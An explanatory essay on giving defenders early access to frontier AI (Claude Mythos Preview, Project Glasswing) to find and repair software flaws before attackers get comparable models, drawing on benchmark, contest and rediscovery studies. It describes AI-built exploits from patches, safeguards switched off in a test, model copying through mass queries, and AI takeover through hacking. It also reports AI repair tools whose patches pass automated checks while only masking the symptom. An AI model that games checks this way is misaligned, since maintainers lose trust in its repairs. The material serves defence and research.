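# Using early access to frontier AI to harden software before offensive capabilities spread

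## What is the proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Under the proposal for early access, the companies that build the strongest AI models would give them first to the people who maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers have models as capable. Anthropic, an American AI company, put this into practice in April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available, and instead gave it to selected technology companies and open-source organisations to search the software they depend on for flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no interest in using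 them safely.

The change from earlier models was abrupt. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that had already been patched. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned those flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. But they think attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if developers release such models carelessly, so they gave defenders the model first.

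### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or stop a system. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to do harm. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be difficult. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that a single serious flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website's code inside a walled-off process and an attacker needs further flaws to get out. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists. A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. Patches come from maintainers, the people or groups responsible for a piece of software, who are often volunteers.

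The oldest flaw that Mythos Preview had found by April had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. In 1998 its programmers added a feature that lets one computer report to another exactly which pieces of a transmission have arrived, and they made two mistakes in it. One was harmless by itself, and the other was in code that no ordinary input could reach, but together they let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over the network.

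Carlini and colleagues put the source code in a computing environment cut off from the internet and used a paragraph of plain English to ask the model to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might lie, runs the software to check, and writes a report with a demonstration. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up a flaw along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic then triages the reports, checking whether each flaw is real, new and serious. It has another copy of the model read each report and weed out the trivial ones, and it pays professional testers to check the most serious by hand before it tells the maintainers. OpenBSD's maintainers then repaired the flaw.

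At that point the software was fixed, but many machines were still vulnerable because everyone who ran an OpenBSD firewall had to install the patch. The time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed flaw reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but a skilled person can still find the flaw by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. People with that skill used to be scarce, but in a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

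### The condition

The head start, a term that Anthropic also uses in *Claude Project Glasswing*, is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. For any particular flaw on any particular machine, early access works if

*head start > time to find + time to triage + time to repair + time to release + time to install.*

The steps happen in sequence, so a delay in any of them adds directly to the total time. Finding flaws is now the quick step. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because Anthropic checks reports by hand to avoid overwhelming maintainers. A flaw can therefore spend most of its time waiting in a queue. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this to hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors could treat the illness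 but patients arrived faster than the wards could take them.

A rough calculation shows how tight the timing is. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) have lagged the best models by about eight months, or roughly 240 days. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it. If a maintainer needs all 135 days to produce a fix, a flaw reported on the first day of the head start leaves 105 days for installation, and a flaw reported in the fifth month is fixed only after the head start ends. A faster maintainer would leave much more time for installation. Even when fixes are released on the same schedule, they can be installed in time on a browser that updates itself but too late on a water plant's control system.

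Releasing a patch also makes the flaw easier to exploit. Before the release, an attacker has to discover the flaw, so the defenders' head start is a large advantage. Afterwards, the patch helps reveal the flaw, and a weaker model may be enough to exploit it. Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also build exploits from patches, though fewer of them, once it had switched off their safeguards (the refusal training, monitoring and filters that a developer uses to prevent misuse). So even if defenders find, triage and fix a flaw and release the patch promptly, attackers can still exploit it before users install the patch, with months of the head start left.

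The head start could end early in several ways. A rival developer may release a comparable model without restrictions, or someone may publish one with open weights. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already discovered new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. Thieves may also steal a model, or copy its abilities by sending it large numbers of queries. Anthropic has identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges involved in such copying, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

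Defenders need more time when there are more flaws to fix and when they are more cautious about patching. Maintainers test a patch before release because a bad one can do more damage than the flaw it fixes; in 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. After release, administrators test the patch again on their own systems and wait for a time when an interruption would be acceptable.

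In *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, the American think tank R Street doubts that access is the right thing to adjust. It argues that defenders have always had to find and patch flaws before hackers used them, and that there are better strategies than rationing the leading tools. The basic requirement is indeed unchanged, but AI has not sped up every step equally. Anyone with a strong enough model can now find flaws easily, while testing and installing patches still take human time, and the case for a head start rests on that mismatch. R Street's objection is stronger on where to put the effort, because a month saved in patching is worth as much as a month added to the head start, and the saving lasts after the head start has ended.

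### Defensive acceleration and adaptation buffers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out an earlier, broader version of the proposal in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that societies should advance technologies that help people protect themselves rather than attack others. He called this d/acc, in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and credited the core idea to earlier writing in the effective altruism movement on "differential technology development". His reasons were partly political, since he thought people have less need of a powerful protector where defence is easy. Switzerland, in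 his example, owes its devolved government in part to its mountains. For computers, he had in mind measures such as hardened operating systems, replacements for passwords, and applications that run inside a browser and cannot reach the rest of the machine.

This makes Buterin's work an awkward precedent for Project Glasswing. The same essay criticises plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that they use it wisely, and an early-access programme lets a company decide who counts as a defender. In the follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin asked for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

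Buterin also responded there to the criticism he had found most compelling. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world doesn't have time just to build good things and must also slow the bad ones. He proposed legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in the course of a catastrophe, which would give them a strong motive to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He regarded both measures as stopgaps, because whatever takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. The time gained therefore has to be used to build lasting defences.

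Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about cost. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was disputing a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but matching any given level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. Toner reckons that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments can therefore monitor the few developers at the frontier, but preventing everyone from getting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, would take ever more intrusive control and work less and less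 well.

That leaves delay, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. It is the limited period between an ability's first appearance in frontier models, the most capable of their time, and its wide spread. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Toner saw two ways to lengthen it. Developers can slow the spread somewhat, for instance by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation begins sooner. Besides searching code with AI, Toner's idea of preparation includes teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what is coming and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack, although Toner disclaims expertise in security and offers these as sketches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation to complement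 restrictions on the models.

Toner leaves open whether the buffer would be long enough. Infrastructure operators may find it too hard to change their practices in time. Someone may also discover a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. A more hopeful idea is that defenders could stay ahead permanently by always having a newer model than attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, in some cases.

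Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped to develop the idea of "differential access" (deciding who gets which AI capability so that defenders gain more than attackers), apply the buffer idea to Glasswing. In their view, it gains time but includes no plan for using that time. They point out that China kept Covid-19 out for two years and then suffered a wave of deaths, because its vaccines were weaker and too few of its older people had taken them. They also note that waiting delays the public's access to useful models, and that outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model they are not allowed to use.

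### Three different aims

Supporters of early access have different goals. Some want software with fewer flaws. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Repairs are easy to count, but the count doesn't directly measure how many flaws remain, and programmers keep writing new code.

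Fixing more software flaws does not automatically reduce the number of successful attacks, which would matter more to most people. A patch prevents no attacks if nobody installs it or if no attacker would ever have found the flaw. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

A further aim is safety from AI systems that act on their own, and Buterin and Toner differ on this. Buterin lists hacking first among the ways an AI might take over the world, and cyber-defence as the remedy. Toner explicitly leaves takeover out of the argument and is much less confident that adaptation would help against machines more capable than people. The inequality is of little use here because it compares defenders with attackers who get the same capability later. An AI system acting on its own might be the newest model, in which case defenders would have no head start.

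People who worry about that case, or who doubt that defenders can react fast enough, tend to favour hardening, which means making systems harder to attack in advance by repairing flaws or redesigning what produces them. Defenders who rely on reacting have to notice, understand and stop an attack while it is under way, and an attack that an AI carries out at machine speed may be over before anyone has read the first alert. With hardening, people do the slow work before the attack begins. Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters already running in buildings have cut transmission so far that masks and staying at home when infected are enough to end it, even though only about 60% of people take these precautions.

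Firefox provides a real example. In recent years, outside researchers had sent Mozilla several clever ways of breaking out of the browser's walled-off process, all by the same general route. Instead of patching them one at a time, Mozilla changed the design to close that route by default. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI-driven searches, they saw many attempts to get out that way. The new design had stopped them all without anyone having to detect or respond to them. However, Mozilla knew which route to close because people had already found and reported it.

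## How do AI systems find and repair software flaws?

For decades, programmers have searched for software flaws automatically, mostly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. Fuzzing is cheap to run and requires no understanding of the program, but it is slow to reach rare conditions. In OSS-Fuzz projects, fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability.

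Fuzzers missed a flaw for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to handle video. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Its programmers used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". This was harmless in practice because ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets the number that means "none". FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour of a real one, and writes outside its own memory. Fuzzers had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic, but random changes to a video file are very unlikely to produce the one value that triggers the flaw.

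Mythos Preview found the flaw by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, since an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000 in all, turned up several other flaws.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw also depended on an extreme number, which one of the two mistakes let in. OpenBSD compares such numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which works only when they are fairly close together. This number was so far outside the normal range that the comparisons placed it both below one limit and above a higher one, so the program ran code that should have been unreachable. Someone who reads the code can work out that such a number exists, while a fuzzer has to generate it by chance.

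### Finding a flaw and proving it

Carlini and colleagues first have the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets data from the internet or checks passwords gets a 5. They then start many copies of the model, each on a different file, so that hundreds of runs don't all find the same mistake. Each copy tests its guesses by running the program, adding debugging code when needed, and returns to the code when a guess fails. It ends by either demonstrating a flaw or concluding that there is none. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it.

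Language models can make up plausible flaws, so demonstrating a flaw matters more than explaining it. For many flaws, a tool called a sanitizer can check the demonstration automatically. Programmers build a test copy of the program with extra checks around risky operations, and these checks crash the copy and produce an error report whenever it misuses memory. A single input that sets off the sanitizer proves that the program has a memory error, however the model found that input. When Anthropic's researchers had the older Opus 4.6 search Firefox and sent Mozilla 112 reports, every one turned out to be real.

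A crash doesn't show how much a flaw matters, so Anthropic's triage also has to judge severity. Its professional testers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked by hand. Sanitizers catch only certain kinds of mistake, chiefly memory errors, which make up more than 70% of the serious flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, according to Wang and colleagues. A login page that admits the wrong person doesn't crash, so finding that flaw requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

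Google's Big Sleep, an earlier system, narrowed the search by starting from old flaws. Attackers kept finding variants of flaws that programmers had already patched, and fuzzers kept missing them. Google Project Zero (2024), a security research team, therefore gave Big Sleep a known flaw and had it look for similar mistakes. It found one in SQLite, a widely used database program, that both OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed. In July 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep and Google's threat analysts had identified another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers who were about to use it. Google had reported the system's first 20 discoveries by that August, as Meserole notes in testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

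### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest for systems that both find and patch flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran for two years until August 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstruct the contest from the teams' code and the organisers' records. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use, and its system had to work for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, and lost points if too many of its submissions were wrong.

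Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

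To see how much of this required AI, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone on the same programs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven teams' systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. The language models helped most where an input had to follow strict rules that random changes would break, such as the format of a PDF or a spreadsheet. They were also good at finding flaws in small, recent code changes. They failed on flaws that required several consecutive steps of encryption arithmetic, because their errors accumulated.

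The final scores are a poor guide to which method works best. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space when prepared for testing, which probably disabled the systems of two of the leading competitors. A team that reliably ran standard fuzzing and a simple patching tool could have finished in the top three.

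### Why a patch is harder to check

One input is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a correct patch has to block every input that could trigger the flaw and leave the program's proper behaviour unchanged for all others. Nobody can try every input, so the usual procedure is to rebuild the program with the patch, replay the input that caused the crash, and run the project's own tests, which cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

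To measure how often automatic checks miss wrong patches, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair tools the crash report and triggering input for each of the 63 planted flaws. Anthropic's Claude Code produced patches that passed every check for 53 flaws, but security experts judged 20 of them wrong. The other tool's patches passed for 57 flaws, and 26 of those were wrong. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run when the real mistake was that the loop never ended. Another patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges.

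The two highest-scoring teams in the contest did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate teams tested each patch against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes, or had a language model criticise the patch. A maintainer who accepted the top two teams' patches without reading them would still install a bad one about every fifth or sixth time.

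These figures come from 2025 models, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find, prove and then repair 920 past flaws. The systems usually succeeded at the repair and failed more often at finding and proving the flaw. This looks like the reverse of the AI Cyber Challenge result, but the way patches were marked may partly explain the difference. A patch passed if it stopped the crash and satisfied the developers' tests, and the wrong patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had also passed automatic checks of this kind. Shi and colleagues did have experts confirm that the tests covered the code around each flaw, which should catch some bad patches. Many of the repairs were also small, with the median official fix changing seven lines in one file.

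Other tests show a wide gap between code that works and code that is secure. Luca Compagna of the security vendor Endor Labs ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities. Its code passed the functional tests in 59.8% of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0% (Compagna, 2026). OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%, according to Endor Labs. The company also had to watch for models that remembered the published fix instead of working one out. Its tasks aren't directly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, but the results are a reason not to assume that better programming skill has solved repair.

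Google DeepMind built its repair system, CodeMender, around this difficulty. It uses a debugger and other analysis tools to trace a crash to its origin, which may be far from where the program failed. In one example, the crash report showed that a program had written past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in a document. A separate model compares the old and new code for unintended changes, and CodeMender revises the patch if the model finds any. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it.

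CodeMender can also rewrite code that has no known flaw. Its developers used it to annotate parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the compiler would add checks on memory use. Attackers had used a flaw in that library against iPhones in 2023. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that flaw, and most similar flaws in the annotated parts, impossible to exploit.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. The fuzzer finds flaws with almost no false reports, and CodeMender proposes repairs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that most projects couldn't afford to have a frontier model scan their code continuously. The service covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs, where CodeMender can test its repairs against the original crash. Google's engineers still review each proposed patch, a step that Kilian and Ingram call temporary. The engineers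 also withhold patches from projects that don't accept AI-written code, because many maintainers have found that such contributions take more time than they save.

### How exceptional was Mythos Preview?

Much of the argument over Mythos Preview has drawn on CyberGym, a test that Wang and colleagues built from OSS-Fuzz's records. It contains 1,507 old flaws from 188 projects. For each one, the model gets the unpatched code and a written description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one, so a crash caused by some other flaw doesn't count. Human experts need about five hours for this kind of task. The test measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found and described, which is easier than discovering one.

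In 2025 the best models scored about 20%. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a score of 83.1%, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, uses 74% for Opus 4.6, based on a note Anthropic published with its next model. This narrows the gap from about 17 points to 9. By June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 81.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.1 68.7%, according to the score tracker LLM Stats.

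CyberGym can no longer separate the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. That would limit scores to about 95%, and Epoch AI suspects the real ceiling is lower. Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that other tests can no longer separate the strongest models either. Researchers have been building harder ones.

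Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, including some of the new ones, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits, so the finding applies mainly to that skill. Mythos 5, a successor that Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better.

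Others see no jump. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, puts the model at most a few weeks ahead of trend in cyber skills and essentially level with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI suggests that such comparisons can show little difference because some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to defenders, and some relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. Meserole, who heads an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, also told Congress that the model was on trend. But Meserole's main numerical evidence was a test of general programming, on which researchers had forecast a score of 87% by early 2026 and Mythos Preview got 93%. A model could be roughly on trend in general programming and still be well ahead at building exploits.

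The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and patching flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models identified a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model identified the whole mechanism and another identified most of it, but a third reported that the code was sound.

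These tests left out most of the search for the flaw. Fort had already picked out the faulty function, told the models that it handled data from the network, and asked them to assess it for vulnerabilities, whereas Mythos Preview had started with the whole program. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the patched code, Fort ran six models on the patched FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one correctly reported no vulnerability every time, and three reported a vulnerability on every run.

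False alarms like these would overwhelm anyone scanning a large program. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model flags all of those and half of the sound ones. Reviewers would get about 500 false alarms for every real flaw. Fort accepts that small models need a system around them to choose targets and check results, and argues that this system matters more than the model. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort also reports that AISLE's system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This shows that Mythos Preview missed flaws that other tools could find, but not which would find more from the same starting point.

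Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, also favour the sceptics. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and made four false reports. Elsewhere, discoveries rose sharply after Mythos Preview's release, but so did spending on the search, and Epoch AI could not separate the model's effect from that of the extra spending.

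An experiment by Carlini and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison, because it ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the most serious category, complete control of the program's execution, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did. On these figures, Mythos Preview was perhaps twice as good at making programs fail, and its ability to take them over was largely new.

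Early access probably gave defenders a longer head start in building exploits than in finding flaws, since anyone could already search for flaws with older models. Building exploits is useful to defenders because a model that can build a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real before a maintainer has to. Epoch AI thinks this is part of the reason Mythos Preview makes fewer false reports.

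## Why would searching first favour the defender?

Defenders and attackers can run the same model on the same code, so a head start helps one side more than the other only if it has a lasting effect. The standard argument is that finding a flaw helps a defender more than an attacker. Once a maintainer repairs the flaw and users install the patch, no attacker can exploit it, even one who would have found it years later. An attacker's discovery helps only the people who know about it, and only until a maintainer repairs the flaw because someone else found it or noticed the attacks.

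A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before an attacker uses it. Across a whole program, the advantage of searching first depends on how many flaws there are and how often two searchers find the same one. If a program has 50 flaws and attackers would find the same ones as defenders, a few months of repairs could leave attackers with almost nothing. If the number of flaws is practically endless and each searcher finds different ones, defenders could repair hundreds without making an attacker's work noticeably harder.

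Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), even questioned whether defenders should search at all. Rescorla, a security engineer, imagined a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a patch, and the patch brings attacks on everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, then somebody notices, and the patch and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

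*chance of rediscovery × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks.*

If secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 50%. If they do a quarter as much, the chance has to be above 80%. AI probably increases both the chance of rediscovery and the harm from public attacks, since it makes it easier for attackers to rediscover flaws and to build exploits from patches. But the harm from public attacks also depends on how long users take to install the patch. If everyone installed it at once, that harm would be close to zero, and reporting would be worthwhile even if rediscovery were rare.

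### Few flaws or an endless supply?

Security experts have long disagreed about how common flaws are. According to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), Dan Geer thought flaws were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them, while Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful.

If flaws are sparse, searchers should find fewer as a program ages. To test this, Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities to count the flaws reported each quarter for one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. None of the four showed a statistically significant decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the four years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. The results couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, though they didn't prove that the supply of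 flaws was endless.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), suspected that the index was the problem, because it often omitted older versions that a flaw affected and so made flaws look younger than they were. They instead used OpenBSD's source code history to work out when each flaw had appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been reported, which would leave about 40 unreported.

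This is real evidence that defenders can use up a supply of flaws, but the work was slow. Half of the old flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect lost interest. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the study period, but nobody reported it. An estimate of how many flaws remain includes only those that searchers of a given ability could find, so a stronger model can enlarge the supply even if the code doesn't change.

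Programmers also add new flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. Ozment and Schechter's figures suggest that repairs can still have a lasting effect, because at least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version they studied had not changed since the first.

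### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016, and checked how often outsiders discovered and published the underlying flaws. Outsiders exposed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. At those rates, people searching as they did then would have exposed very few of the flaws in an attacker's stock during an eight-month head start.

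Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. They counted how often two different parties had reported the same serious flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or the encryption library OpenSSL. The overall rate was 12.7%. Among the three larger products, it ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The true rate may be higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public, so the count misses anyone who would have found it later.

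The two studies compared different kinds of searchers. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group, which wanted flaws suited to exploits, with the public, and they suggest that the two looked for different flaws using different methods. Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported flaws to the same software makers, sometimes after using the same fuzzing tools. This difference would help explain why Herr and colleagues found a higher rate of overlap, and it suggests that overlap depends on how similar the searchers are as well as on how many flaws exist.

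A low rate of overlap is also ambiguous. Suppose two people search a program independently, each finds 100 flaws, and 10 of them are on both lists. Each has found a tenth of the flaws the other found, so each has probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 1,000. But if both are drawn to the same easy flaws, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. Two companies that scanned a program with the same model could find nearly identical lists of flaws and wrongly conclude that hardly any were left.

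### Do AI searchers overlap more than people did?

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, think that different people using AI tools often find the same flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tarreau added that two people now found the same flaw every day, which had never happened before. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". He concluded that flaws found with AI are more or less by definition not secret.

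More searching would have produced more duplicates even if the searchers had nothing in common. Reports rose roughly twentyfold, so the number of pairs of reports that could match rose about 400-fold. Controlled tests are better evidence of overlap because they give different models the same code.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), researchers ran each of 24 model configurations twice. Of the confirmed flaws that either run found, both runs found between 35% and 83%, depending on the configuration. If the two runs found similar numbers of flaws, then between half and nine-tenths of the flaws found in one run were also found in the other. Different models also found many of the same flaws. Of the 265 flaws found in all, only 38 were found by just one model, although the best model found only 160.

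In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had already discovered with its AI system. When the models first prepared a briefing on the code and then made four passes each, the best one found 65 flaws and all ten together found 84. All ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If their successes had been independent, at the same individual success rates, we would expect all ten to agree on fewer than one flaw, so the models tend to find and miss the same flaws. Of the 21 that every model found, 18 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of much of the internet's infrastructure.

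Both tests overstate the overlap that would occur outside a laboratory. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, whereas real attackers choose their own targets. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) also suggests that the easiest flaws account for much of the agreement. Of the 158 known flaws that models found, 134 turned up in all five identical runs, but half of the models' other reports turned up in only one. Some of those other reports may have been false alarms.

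Different models are less likely to find the same flaw when it is hard to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts at each of six flaws associated with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Repairing a flaw that weaker models can't find helps only once attackers get a stronger model.

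So searchers using similar models probably find the same flaws more often than people did, especially easier flaws. But the 2017 figures aren't directly comparable, because they came from people searching whole products over years.

### What repair and overlap are worth together

An invented example shows how the two interact. A program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders find 600 of them and repair some. Attackers later get a comparable model, and their search would turn up 600 of the original 1,000. The number of flaws they can still use is

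*600 − (flaws that both sides find × share of the defenders' finds that they repair).*

If both sides find the same flaws, they have 600 in common. If their finds are independent, defenders have found 60% of what attackers find, so they have 360 in common. In the last row of the table, the searches are also independent but the program has 10,000 flaws, so the two sides have only about 36 in common.

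| What the two sides find | Left to attackers after 20% repair | Left to attackers after 90% repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same 600 flaws | 480 | 60 |
| Independent finds, 1,000 flaws in all | 528 | 276 |
| Independent finds, 10,000 flaws in all | 593 | 568 |

At 20% repair, it matters little whether the two sides find the same flaws. In the smaller program, complete overlap saves only 48 flaws compared with independent finds, whereas at 90% repair it saves 216. Overlap helps defenders only if they carry out repairs, so a defensive effort that finds flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them gains little from it.

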